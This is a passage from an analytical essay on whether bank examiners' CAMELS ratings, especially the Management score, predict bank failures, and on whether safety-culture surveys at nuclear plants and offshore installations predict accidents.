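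Banks' accounts did not predict failure well four or five years ahead either. Only about 0.5% of banks failed in that period, so even if 2.4% of the banks on a short list fail, nearly all the banks listed are false alarms.

The American Banker piece that called for an end to CAMELS complained that failed banks had kept good ratings until shortly before they failed. Of the ratings that banks held in the five years before failure, 52% were 1 or 2. Hardly any bank had a good rating in the last year, so the share in the first four must have been higher, at roughly 63% if each year counts equally. The complaint is therefore fair for most of the period but wrong for the final year. By comparison, 90% of survivors' ratings were 1 or 2. A rating of 1 was a good sign, because survivors had it more than five times as often as banks within five years of failure. A rating of 2 was of very little use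 to supervisors, because it was the most common rating in both groups.

Hindsight is one reason the accounts might predict failure less well in practice than these results suggest. The researchers fitted each forecast only to data from earlier years, but they chose the three measures knowing which ones had predicted past failures, including those in the 2008 crisis. An examiner in 2005 could not have known which measures would predict the 2008 failures.

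Examiners also improve the accounts. In a quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downwards and a 2% chance of revising it upwards. Revisions that followed examinations account for up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years. When Correia and colleagues repeated the solvency and funding forecast without the revisions, its AUC for years two and three fell only from 0.81 to 0.80. But this test does not rule out a larger effect, since banks that expect an examiner may report more honestly in the first place.

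The ratings may also be more accurate than they appear, because a bank that recovers after examiners step in still counts as a false alarm, and examiners have more time to act when the prediction horizon is long.

*Why do banks disappear?* (Wheelock and Wilson, 2000) used accounting data to estimate how efficiently US banks were run between 1984 and 1993, and treated efficiency as a measure of management quality. Inefficient banks were more likely to fail and less likely to be acquired. An examiner's opinion of a bank's managers should therefore be compared with measures of management that anyone can calculate from the accounts.

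### Why examiners missed fast loan growth

Loan growth alone predicted failures four or five years away better than the ratings did. The fifth of banks that had grown fastest over three years were no more likely to fail in the following year than banks with average growth, but they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to fail in years four and five. Banks with a composite rating of 4 had about the same extra risk at that distance, compared with banks rated 1. In the last year before failure, the slowest-growing banks were more likely to fail, because by then a failing bank has usually stopped lending and begun to shrink.

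*Failing Banks* describes the same sequence over a much longer period. Losses often follow a lending boom, and a failing bank's assets typically rise and then fall over its last decade.

Examiners gave fast-growing banks only slightly worse ratings than other banks. Between 2000 and 2007, when lending was growing rapidly, the share of banks rated 3, 4 or 5 stayed historically low. A growing bank can look healthy on most of what examiners score, because new loans bring in interest and fees immediately but take time to go bad.

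Correia and colleagues suggest two explanations. Examiners may have underestimated the chance of a downturn, as bank investors did. Or they may have seen the risk but hesitated to act, because holding back a sound, growing bank is economically and politically damaging. The figures give some support to the second explanation. Fewer than 2% of the fastest-growing banks failed in year four or five, so an examiner who downgraded them all would have been wrong about nearly every one. The examiner would also have had to defend each downgrade to managers who could point to rising profits.

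A third possibility is that ratings stay close to the latest accounts and the previous rating, which leaves little room for a forecast. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) studied a related scale that the Federal Reserve uses for bank holding companies, based on 25,245 examinations of 2,593 companies from 2005 to 2023. Earlier ratings, financial data and market prices explained 70% to 80% of the variation in new ratings. The rest reflected private information and the examiner's judgement, and examiners departed further from the predicted rating when they visited in person or worked near the bank.

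Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that examiners' ratings, compared with what the data predicted, were most lenient during the 2008 crisis and strictest in 2014, after Congress had tightened the rules. They became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. When an examiner was unexpectedly lenient, the share of the company's loans that went bad later rose by 0.1 percentage points, against an average of 1.3%. If the lenient examiners had known something good about these companies, that share should have fallen. Either the examiners were too optimistic, or the companies took the lenient rating as permission to take more risk.

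### How quickly a rating goes stale

Until the 1990s, the usual explanation for a missed failure was that the rating was old. Many banks went several years without an examination in the late 1980s, a period of frequent failures. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, took the ratings that 9,880 banks had at the end of 1987 and asked how well they predicted the 244 failures between April 1988 and March 1990. (The scale had no S until later.)

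For comparison, they built a forecast from seven figures in the public accounts, including equity, overdue loans and net income. They fitted it to failures in 1986 to 1988 and applied it to the accounts for the end of 1987, as a supervisor could have done at the time. They ranked the banks by each method and counted how many of the failed banks were among the worst 10%.

| Banks included, by age of rating | Number of banks | Failures in the worst 10% by rating | Failures in the worst 10% by accounts |
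|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters old | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters old | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters old | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All ratings | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| Only ratings from 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Fresh ratings predicted failure slightly better than the accounts, perhaps by a bank or two. Once ratings three quarters old were included, the accounts were clearly better, and for the oldest ratings the gap was very wide. Cole and Gunther had expected fresh ratings to do much better than the accounts, because examiners see everything in the accounts and confidential information as well. They thought the accounts did so well because examiners had just corrected them.

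They also pointed out that forecasts based on banks' accounts need data on about 50 to 100 failures, and only 11 US banks failed in 1994. Examiners can rate a bank even when there are no recent failures to study.

Hirtle and Lopez (1999) estimated that ratings last longer, finding that the information from an examination remains useful for six to twelve quarters. Lopez (1999), summarising the research in *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?*, puts the figure at only three to six quarters for troubled banks. The information also went out of date faster around 1990, when many banks were in difficulty.

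The two estimates differ because the researchers asked different questions. Cole and Gunther asked whether an old rating or the latest accounts predicted failure better. Hirtle and Lopez asked whether an old rating added anything to the latest accounts, which it can do even if it is the weaker predictor. They also predicted the bank's next rating rather than its failure. Examiners may be reluctant to depart far from their predecessors' opinion, in which case an old rating would help to predict the next one even if it were wrong about the bank. Six to twelve quarters is best read as an upper limit, as Lopez treated it.

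Ratings are less likely to be out of date now, because a 1991 law made regular examinations compulsory. When Correia and colleagues used only the quarters in which examiners had just visited, they got similar results to those for all quarters. Outdated ratings therefore don't explain why ratings predict failure poorly four or five years ahead. Even a new rating mostly describes the bank's current condition.

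### What examiners did when interest rates rose

The most recent test concerns the risk of losses on long-term bonds, which was easy to calculate. When interest rates rise, these bonds lose market value, and the banks that hold the most of them lose the most. The Federal Reserve began to raise rates in March 2022, and several banks with large bond holdings failed in 2023. *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* (Gopalan and Granja, 2024) uses the confidential ratings of all US commercial banks from late 2020 to early 2023 to see when examiners reacted. It looks mainly at the scores for liquidity and for sensitivity to market risk, the two that should reflect this risk.

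Before the second quarter of 2022, examiners lowered the sensitivity score at about 6% of the banks they examined, whether a bank held many long-term bonds or few. From then on, they lowered it at about 16% of the most exposed fifth of banks and 8% of the least exposed fifth. They were also less likely to mark down banks that had bought protection against rising rates. This is good evidence that examiners understood the risk. But by the end of March 2022, the median bank's bonds had already lost market value equal to about 1% of its total assets, and one bank in twenty had lost more than 3%. Some delay was unavoidable, because examiners early that year were probably reading accounts from the end of 2021. Even so, the accounts had shown the exposure before prices fell, and it made no difference to the scores.

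Examiners were even slower to respond to losses that were less obvious in the accounts. A bank that declares it will hold a bond until it matures can leave the fall in its price off the balance sheet and report it only in the notes. Examiners began marking banks down for losses on their other bonds in the second quarter of 2022, but did not do so for these losses until the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. Gopalan and Granja found no clear sign that examiners marked down banks that relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit, whose owners are the quickest to withdraw them, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

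The composite rating did not respond to interest-rate risk at any point in the period, although mergers and dividends depend mainly on it. Examiners also lowered the liquidity scores of exposed banks as rates rose in 1988–89 and 1994–95, and the composite responded less. Supervisors did not give much earlier warning by other means either. *How (In)active was Bank Supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* (Granja and Gopalan, 2025), a later presentation of the work, reports no large increase in formal criticisms before the downgrades.

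Too few banks failed in 2023 to show whether these scores predicted failure. Gopalan and Granja test an easier question, whether examiners acted on a known risk before it caused losses, and find that on the whole they did not. Earlier action might not have achieved much by itself. They estimate that if examiners had begun the downgrades two quarters sooner, the banks concerned would have avoided $9.44 billion of losses, about 1% of their core capital.

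The composite rating is therefore a strong signal of failure within a year and a weak one beyond about three. A rating of 4 gives the longest useful notice. Compared with a bank that had a 1, a bank with a 4 was about 2 percentage points more likely to fail in each of the next three years, and about half a point more likely in each of the two years after that. Few of the banks that failed had a 4 early enough for supervisors to use all of that time. Rossi's case for early warning does not hold for the composite, so it depends on whether the Management score falls sooner than the rest.

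## Whether the Management score adds anything to the financial scores

A composite rating does not show which of its six parts moved first. A bank can drop from 2 to 3 because its loans have gone bad, or because an examiner has lost confidence in its directors while the loans are still sound.

Only a downgrade based on the managers would support Rossi's case for early warning, so the useful comparison is between banks with similar accounts and the same scores on the other five components but different Management scores.

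### Why a plain correlation is not enough

The Management score could predict trouble even if examiners learned nothing about managers, because under the 1996 rules they count a bank's overall performance towards it, and poor performance tends to persist. A bank with weak profits this year is likely to get a low score and to report weak profits again next year. A researcher who ignored the accounts would mistake this persistence for foresight by examiners.

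Failure is also so rare that the comparison needs many examinations. Suppose that banks with a 2 on everything fail at a rate of 0.25% a year, and that banks with a 3 on Management and a 2 on everything else fail at a rate of 0.5%. A researcher would need about 9,400 examinations of each kind of bank to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Correia and colleagues had more than 200,000 examinations, so the Federal Reserve's files would be large enough if about one examination in twenty gave a 3 on Management and a 2 on everything else.

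Most researchers study outcomes that are more common than failure, such as loans going bad or a downgrade at the next examination, which gives them plenty of cases. But most banks survive a rise in bad loans, so a score that predicts bad loans well may still predict failure poorly.

### "CAMELS" studies that contain no CAMELS ratings

Many academic papers with CAMELS in the title don't use the ratings. Outsiders can't get them, so researchers pick a public accounting ratio to stand in for each letter. Capital, earnings and liquidity are fairly easy to represent this way. For Management, a common choice is the bank's operating costs as a share of its income, on the theory that good managers keep costs low.

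This ratio has little to do with what examiners score. *Subjective Assessment of Managerial Performance and Decisionmaking in Banking* (2022), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes the Management rating as covering a broad range of subjective factors, including working relationships and the quality of oversight. A bank that dismisses half its risk managers will cut its costs and look better managed by this ratio, even though an examiner would probably give it a worse Management rating.

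A paper of this kind compares one set of outcome measures with another. If its "M" predicts failure, that is evidence about cost control, not about examiners. Cost control may well matter, as Wheelock and Wilson found when they studied how efficiently banks were run. Readers can usually tell from the description of the data whether a paper uses genuine ratings, which are whole numbers from 1 to 5 taken from an agency's confidential files. At least one of the researchers on such a paper has usually worked for an agency or with one.

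### What the score predicts

In a working paper for the OCC, Gaul and Jones (2021) used the real ratings from 1984 to 2020. They found that both the composite rating and the Management component on its own significantly predicted banks' later performance and risk, including return on assets and the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. The period includes both the bank failures of the late 1980s and the 2008 crisis, so the result does not depend on a single property bust, as the failure forecasts of Correia and colleagues largely do.

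This is the most direct evidence in favour of the Management score, but it is incomplete. With decades of ratings, even a small effect can be statistically significant. The claim that Management predicts performance "on its own" is also weaker than the claim that it helps a forecaster who already has the accounts and the other five scores, and the Bank Policy Institute denies the second claim. Finally, the score may predict return on assets because weak profits lower the score and then persist, a problem that affects this outcome more than any other.

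Gaul and Jones also found that when more banks had high-risk composite ratings, bank lending shrank and unemployment rose over the following quarters. Examiners may have spotted a downturn early, or their downgrades may have made banks lend less.

An FDIC study looked at lending practices, which are only one part of management. When the agency's examiners reviewed how a bank made and monitored its loans, they also filled in a survey on how risky those practices were. The survey was meant as an early warning, because an examiner who found sloppy lending rules would expect the loans to deteriorate unless the bank tightened the rules. FDIC researchers tested the answers with two models, one to forecast changes in banks' ratings and the other to forecast their bad loans.

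The examiners' survey answers predicted later bad loans. This supports the central claim of people like Rossi, because the examiners judged a process before the losses occurred. But the survey added little once the researchers accounted for the bank's examination ratings. Examiners had apparently already put most of what they knew about lending practices into those ratings.

Examiners consider loan policies and underwriting, the checks a bank makes before it lends, when they score both Asset quality and Management. Much of the useful information about process could therefore be in the Asset quality score, which is treated as financial. If so, the Bank Policy Institute could be right that the Management score is redundant, and Rossi could also be right that examiners who look at processes learn something about future losses.

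### How much weight examiners give to management

*Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), a revision of the paper that Flowers cited to Congress, is the most detailed study of how examiners use the score. It models the composite rating as a weighted sum of the six components and estimates the weights from the ratings that examiners gave. Management received nearly 50% of the total weight, compared with about 17% if the components had been weighted equally.

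The earlier version, *Noisy Experts?* (2024), gives more detail on the data, which cover 13,020 examinations led by 2,272 examiners between 1998 and early 2020. The researchers kept only state-chartered banks whose examiners changed regularly, which left out the largest banks, and they excluded special examinations of problem banks. The sample therefore provides evidence mainly about ordinary small and regional banks, and rather little about the giant banks whose lobbyists have complained loudest.

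Agarwal and colleagues suggest that examiners rely on management because people trust face-to-face impressions too much. But examiners may simply have been following the 1996 rules, which tell them to give the Management component "special consideration" when they set the composite. Before proposing to revise the system, the supervisory agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025. According to the FFIEC, they also found that Management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years.

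A heavy weight on one component matters most at banks where that component's score differs from the rest. The table shows the weighted average for two invented banks that score 2 on every component except Management.

| Weight on Management | Bank with a 3 on Management | Bank with a 4 on Management |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth (equal weights) | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| 40% | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 3.00 |
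| 60% | 2.60 | 3.20 |

Examiners have to give a whole number. If they round to the nearest one, an examiner who puts 40% of the weight on Management would give the first bank a 2, and an examiner who puts 60% on it would give a 3, so they would disagree about whether the bank is satisfactory despite agreeing on every component. Real examiners do not calculate an average, but Agarwal and colleagues found that they also weighted the components differently, even when they agreed on the component scores. Examiners also treated relatively objective matters, such as whether a bank had enough capital, as open to interpretation.

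### How much examiners disagree

To measure the disagreement, the researchers predicted each bank's rating from its state, the quarter, and figures in its accounts such as capital, profits, overdue loans and loan growth. They called the gap between the actual and predicted ratings the examiner's discretion. Part of this gap may come from things the examiner learned that the accounts don't show, such as that nobody checks the loan files, and the rest comes from the examiner's temperament.

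Rotating examiners makes it possible to separate an examiner's harshness from problems that a bank's accounts don't show. Examiners in a given state take turns at different banks, in an order that has little to do with the banks' quality, so no examiner should keep drawing banks with hidden problems. If one examiner gives consistently harsher ratings than the accounts would suggest, the harshness comes from the examiner.

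The effects were large enough to matter to a bank. *Noisy Experts?* simulated banks that would have had a 2 without examiner discretion. At each examination, such a bank had a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse because of who examined it, which would bring extra supervision. It had a 5.0% chance of getting a 1, which would bring less supervision than it should have. In the same data, 6.7% of banks with a 2 moved to a 3 at the next examination, so 4.2% is not small by comparison.

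An undeserved 3 at a sound bank is a false alarm. Examiners who rely heavily on their opinion of the managers can more easily raise false alarms than those who rely on capital, although the study found disagreement about both management and capital.

### Whether discretion helps prediction

Agarwal and colleagues tested replacing examiners' ratings with a formula based on the accounts, and the formula did worse. The part of the rating that the accounts could not explain predicted which banks would deteriorate, so examiners' discretion was not pure noise.

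The test had to allow for the rating's own effect on the bank. The researchers found that banks assigned a harsher examiner by chance raised more capital and lent less over the following years, so a correct warning could look like a false alarm. They therefore looked at the near-term performance of loans made before the examination, because a downgrade can make a bank more careful about new borrowers but can't change whom it has already lent to.

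Worse figures might follow a harsh rating simply because the examiner made the bank correct its accounts. In that case, loans should also look worse after a visit from a habitually harsh examiner, but Agarwal and colleagues found that an examiner's general toughness was unrelated to how existing loans later performed. The rating's departure from the particular bank's accounts did predict deterioration, as one would expect if examiners had found something wrong there.

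A downgrade that reflects real problems should be followed by another poor rating, while one that merely frightens the bank into caution should be followed by a better one. On balance, banks that got worse ratings than their accounts justified also got worse ratings the next time. Examiners copying the previous rating does not seem to be the main explanation, since banks that got a harsh rating only because of a harsh examiner tended to get a better one afterwards.

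How examiners' ratings compare with a formula depends on the formula. *Noisy Experts?* compared examiners with a simple one and deliberately left out more advanced methods, on the grounds that machine learning was improving too fast for the result to last. In the revised paper, Agarwal and colleagues used machine-learning models, and these beat the ratings at narrowly targeted forecasts. The models did not reproduce the ratings, which are meant to sum up a bank's condition rather than forecast one thing. Still, a supervisor who only wanted to predict which banks' loans would go bad could do better with such a model than with the ratings.

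Examiners who often departed from the accounts were no better at predicting later trouble than those who seldom did. A reweighted average of the component scores, which limits each examiner's freedom to weight them, also predicted changes in loan performance better than the composite that examiners actually gave. So examiners lost useful information when they combined the components. These results favour fixing the weight that examiners give to the Management score, or at least narrowing its range, but they don't show that the right weight is zero.

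None of these results isolates the Management score. The researchers measured examiners' discretion in the composite rating. Management makes up about half of that rating, but much of the useful information could come from examiners' reading of the loans. The sample is also too small for the comparison of failure rates described above, because only about 1,400 of the 13,020 examinations (11%) ended in a composite of 3 or worse for any reason. Finally, the tests cover the near term. They indicate that examiners see things that are not in the accounts, but not that they see them four or five years before a failure, which Rossi's argument requires.

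### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known case of a poor Management score alongside good scores on everything else. The Federal Reserve published its review on 28 April 2023, seven weeks after the bank failed. The parent company's assets had roughly tripled, from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and it had invested much of the money in long-term bonds.

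The review gives the sequence of warnings.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Examiners issued six findings on the bank's liquidity, including its stress tests and its plans for raising emergency funds |
| May 2022 | Examiners issued three findings, on board oversight, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | Examiners lowered the Management score to 3 |
| November 2022 | Examiners issued a finding on how the bank managed interest-rate risk |
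| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day |
| 10 March 2023 | California's banking regulator closed the bank |

When the bank failed, it had 31 outstanding supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. This gives some support to Rossi's idea of scoring banks by their number of open criticisms, but the evidence would be much stronger if the count had singled out the bank before it failed.

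According to Agarwal and colleagues, the bank had a 2 on each of the other five components, and the 3 on Management pulled its composite down to a 3. Correia and colleagues list the composite as a 2. The first account is probably better because it relies on the Federal Reserve's review and on testimony to the Senate. The component scores in that account match those of the first bank in the table of weights, whose composite falls exactly on the line between a 2 and a 3 if Management carries half the weight.

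The Management score fell first, and it fell before the bank reported any loss. But it fell only about seven months before the failure, which is much less notice than Rossi's argument requires, and a composite of 3 raises the risk of failure within a year only slightly.

The examiners were right to give the bank a low Management score, but they did not follow that judgement through to the risks the managers were mishandling. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, they noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. They were still planning to lower the score for sensitivity to market risk when the bank failed. They scored liquidity as satisfactory despite issuing six findings on it. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not ensured that it fixed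 known weaknesses quickly enough.

One case cannot show how often this happens. Signature Bank failed the same weekend after years of satisfactory Management scores, so the score was a warning at only one of the two banks. If Bowman's figures are a guide, so many large banks were rated less than satisfactory that Silicon Valley Bank would not have stood out.

### What the 2026 revision changes

The FFIEC proposed its revision in May 2026, and most of the changes affect the Management score or its influence on the composite.

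| | 1996 rules | May 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Management's weight in the composite | "Special consideration" | No special consideration |
| Bank's overall performance | Counts towards the Management score | Removed as redundant |
| Response to auditors' and supervisors' recommendations | Counts | Removed |
| Depth of management and plans for succession | Counts | Removed |
| Willingness to serve the community's banking needs | Counts | Removed |
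| Management score of 3 or worse | No need to show a financial risk | Generally requires a material financial risk |
| Factors not on the list | Examiners may add them | Only in exceptional circumstances or as business practices change, with a written explanation |

Examiners could still give a 3 or worse without a material financial risk if the bank's financial reports were unreliable, if it had failed to safeguard its assets, or if it had significantly broken the law. They would still consider whether one person dominates the bank, and whether insiders are overpaid or have conflicts of interest. Findings from specialist reviews, such as those on money laundering, would count only if they affected the bank's financial condition, posed a material financial risk or showed significant breaches of the law. This answers one of Flowers's main complaints.

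Some of these changes should make the Management score more informative. Dropping the bank's overall performance from the criteria removes the most obvious overlap between the score and the accounts. The FFIEC also proposed to delete broad language about management's ability to control risk from the other five components and replace it with specific practices, such as cash-flow forecasting under Liquidity. Examiners would then be less likely to count the same weakness several times.

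The threshold for a 3, by contrast, would reduce what the Management score adds to the financial scores. If examiners can mark managers down only when a material financial risk has resulted, a poor Management score will usually come with a financial risk that the other components should also reflect. Fewer banks would then have a poor Management score and good scores on everything else, and those are the banks where a supervisor could learn something new from the Management score.

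In its questions to the public, the FFIEC went further and asked whether a less than satisfactory Management score should be rare, and require extra justification from examiners, when a bank's other scores are all satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank had this combination in the summer of 2022, with a 3 on Management and a 2 on both liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Its bond losses were a material financial risk, but its examiners would have had trouble arguing that poor risk management had produced a material risk that their own scores did not show.

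The FFIEC's proposal would also make a composite rating of 4 harder to give. A bank with a 4 would have to show deficient financial performance, and weak risk management would not be enough without a visible decline in the bank's condition or a material financial risk. A 4 gives supervisors the longest useful notice of failure, and they could lose some of that notice if examiners have to wait for results to worsen.

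The proposal does little to reduce the disagreement that Agarwal and colleagues measured. Removing "special consideration" will probably lower the average weight on Management, but examiners could still weight the components differently from bank to bank. The study's results support limits on how far the weights can vary. The FFIEC did ask whether examiners should have to justify a composite driven by a single component, which would be closer to such a limit.

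In its discussion of costs, the FFIEC conceded that the revisions, "although unlikely", might reduce the information in the ratings or set them at the wrong level, and it cited the finding by Correia and colleagues that existing ratings are more informative about failure than balance-sheet measures alone. It added that managers might neglect controls that no longer affected their ratings, and that risks left alone for longer could become more expensive to fix. It expected these costs to be modest but did not quantify them. The agencies used 25 years of component ratings to show how strongly Management influenced the composite. The same data could have helped to answer the more important question for such a revision, which is whether Management had improved forecasts of failure.

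*Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that many commenters, including banks, credit unions and supervisors, told the FFIEC that the new threshold, "material financial risk", was legally ambiguous and would cause problems later. If examiners interpret the phrase differently, the revision could replace disagreement about managers with disagreement about what is material.

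According to Morgan Lewis, suggestions that went beyond the Management score included a separate rating for technology, an exemption for community banks, and publication of composite ratings after 90 or 180 days. Delayed publication would let outsiders see the ratings of banks that survived and check claims about false alarms. It would not settle the argument about Management unless the agencies also published the component scores.

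The FFIEC announced the final version on 4 December 2026. It said the new system keeps the basic structure of the old one and concentrates on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. It did not describe the final changes to the Management score in the announcement, so the details above come from the May proposal, and the FFIEC may have revised some of them after the consultation.

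The FFIEC can only recommend the new system, and each agency has to adopt it separately. Gould said on the same day that the OCC would consider the recommendation and expected to issue its own proposal shortly, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). OCC examiners will keep using the existing ratings until that process is finished. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration have the same decision to make, and state regulators can choose whether to follow. If the agencies switch at different times, two banks with the same weaknesses could temporarily get different Management scores because they have different supervisors. That would be awkward for the banks, but researchers could compare the old and new scores over the same months.

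## Safety culture assessments and later accidents

The composite bank rating predicts failure best in the last year before a bank fails, when its accounts have usually deteriorated too. A reactor or an oil platform may show no such sign before an accident, so an assessment of how the staff think and work would be more useful there than at a bank, if it predicted accidents. Some researchers test whether it does by comparing scores with shutdowns, leaks and injuries, which they use as proxies for major accidents. Others start from a single serious accident and look up what an earlier assessment found.

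### The survey of US nuclear plants

In January 2002 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Safety Culture* (Sorensen, 2002), a research review written for its advisory committee on reactor safety. Sorensen thought the field could not progress until researchers defined safety culture and showed that it was linked to safe operation. The most thorough attempt to show that link in the US nuclear industry came in 2014.

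*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey from the summer of 2010 of 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear plants in the country. The organisers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. Just under half responded, giving 2,876 usable questionnaires, an average of 46 per site. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers to 60 such statements for each site. They compared these averages with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC. The third worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's oversight body, which owns the survey data.

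The table shows the correlations. A negative number means that sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems, and −1 would be a perfect negative correlation.

| Measure | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that inspectors traced to a wider weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 |
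| Of these, findings about human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Of these, findings about spotting and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Wider weaknesses the site was not dealing with adequately | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
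| Staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

With 63 sites, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.25 to be statistically significant. The survey therefore correlated significantly with six of the eleven measures in the same year and seven in the next. Nearly all the correlations have the expected sign, which would be unlikely if the survey measured nothing.

The relationships are modest, however. If survey scores and shutdowns both followed a bell curve and you picked two sites at random, the one with the lower score would have more unplanned shutdowns the next year about 59% of the time. For chemical impurities, the strongest result, the figure would be about 65%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The AUC of the composite bank rating, which has a similar meaning, was 0.96 for failure within a year and 0.66 for failure in the fourth or fifth year. The outcomes are too different for a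 strict comparison, but a safety culture survey seems to predict about as well one year ahead as a bank rating does four or five years ahead.

Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the survey added information to a site's past record. A site with many shutdowns in 2010 may have had demoralised staff that summer and many shutdowns again in 2011, in which case the shutdown record alone would have given the same forecast. Three measures, including shutdowns, correlated significantly with the survey in both years, as one would expect if old problems persisted. Four others became significant only in the second year. Morrow and colleagues suggest that low survey scores may reflect problems that are building up and reach the regulator later. Rossi expects the same pattern with bank managers, and this explanation may be right. But the correlation for weaknesses that a site was not dealing with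 moved only from −0.23 to −0.26, and with so few sites even the larger changes could be due to chance.

Several of the outcomes are also opinions. Inspectors decide which findings reflect a wider weakness, and their findings help to set the level of oversight. A survey that predicts these outcomes is partly predicting what inspectors will think of the plant, much as some banking studies predict the next rating instead of failure. Reports of safety concerns mostly come from the same workforce that answered the survey. The study's strongest and most consistent result was that sites where staff saw less of a "questioning attitude", meaning that people were less prompt to identify and report problems, had more complaints to the NRC. Employees who don't trust their plant to deal with a problem take it to the regulator, so the survey and the complaints may both measure the same distrust.

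The result for chemical impurities is harder to dismiss because the measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Morrow and colleagues see impurities as a sign of careless housekeeping. But sites differed very little on this measure, so a few poor ones could account for the result.

The researchers also split the survey into nine themes and used all nine together to explain each measure. The themes explained 48% of the variation in the next year's complaints to the NRC, but nine unrelated themes would explain about 15% of the variation among 63 sites by chance. After the usual correction for this, the themes explained 39% of the variation in complaints, 15% in chemical impurities and about 10% in both lost output and injuries. For the other seven measures, including shutdowns, they explained 0% to 6%.

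Averaging the answers also hides disagreement within each site. Judging by the study's statistics, differences between sites account for only about 6% of the variation in individual answers, and the rest is disagreement among people at the same plant. Some of this disagreement is predictable, since *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always view safety culture more positively than the people who do the work. More seriously, only about 5% of the respondents were systems engineers, or roughly two per site. If both were worried about a particular valve, the site's average would hardly change.

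### Whether accidents come before the answers

Low scores on a safety culture survey may be a result of earlier accidents. Suppose two plants are equally well run, and one has an unlucky accident in March. Its staff then have reason to rate their employer lower in a June survey, but the lower score doesn't help predict the next accident.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier studies and found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted injuries. So a good part of the correlation between safety climate surveys and accidents probably comes from staff reacting to past accidents, though many people cite it as evidence that the surveys give early warning.

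Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), in a paper for a nuclear waste conference, cite this meta-analysis as part of their evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture does. They infer that safety culture evaluations may serve as a leading indicator, the industry's term for a measure that changes before results do. The meta-analysis does support a link between safety culture and safety performance, but its main result gives reason to doubt that inference.

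An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke (2006) found the opposite pattern. According to Morrow and colleagues, it found an average correlation of 0.22 between safety climate and involvement in accidents in 25 studies that looked back at past accidents, and 0.35 in six studies that followed people forward. If staff were mainly reacting to past accidents, the studies that looked back should have found the stronger link. But only six studies followed people forward, and Clarke's result concerns individuals' involvement in accidents, whereas Beus and colleagues' finding concerns the climate of whole organisations. A worker who thinks that nobody cares about safety may well be more likely to get hurt, even if the average opinion at her plant predicts its injury rate poorly.

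Morrow and colleagues describe three individual studies that followed workplaces over time, which also had mixed results. Zohar (2000) found that the safety climate of work groups in one manufacturing company predicted minor injuries over the next five months. Neal and Griffin (2006) followed work groups for five years and found that a better climate led to more motivation and then to safer behaviour, which led to fewer accidents the next year, but climate did not predict accidents directly. Mearns and colleagues (2003) compared surveys with accident rates on 13 offshore installations. The correlations had the expected sign but were not significant, and they were weaker in the second year than in the first. With 13 installations, only a correlation above about 0.55 would have been significant, and correlations in this field are rarely that strong.

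Improving a score may not help much either. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, surveyed manufacturing employees at the start of a safety programme and again a year later. Employees' views of safety training predicted how safely they behaved. But the size of the change in survey scores did not necessarily match the change in behaviour, so a manager watching only the scores could have misjudged the programme.

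The most encouraging result comes from the North Sea. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compared a survey of 2,188 people at one oil and gas company with oil and gas leaks on 28 offshore installations. Leaks matter much more than minor injuries because platform explosions often begin with a leak. Installations with worse survey scores had more leaks in the following 12 months, and the survey explained more of the differences between installations than technical indicators did.

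Installations with worse scores also had more leaks in the 12 months before the survey. Installations that leak a lot probably go on leaking, and their crews know it. To show that the survey gave early warning, the researchers would have to compare installations with the same leak record but different scores. The same comparison would settle the argument over the Management score, and it is just as hard to find here.

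### Minor injuries and major accidents

Most of this research counts injuries. If Hopkins is right that a plant's injury rate can fall while the danger of an explosion grows, a survey that predicts injuries well could still fail to predict explosions. BP's Texas City refinery is the usual example. An explosion there in 2005 killed 15 workers and injured more than 170 others, although BP had worked hard on personal safety and done well at it.

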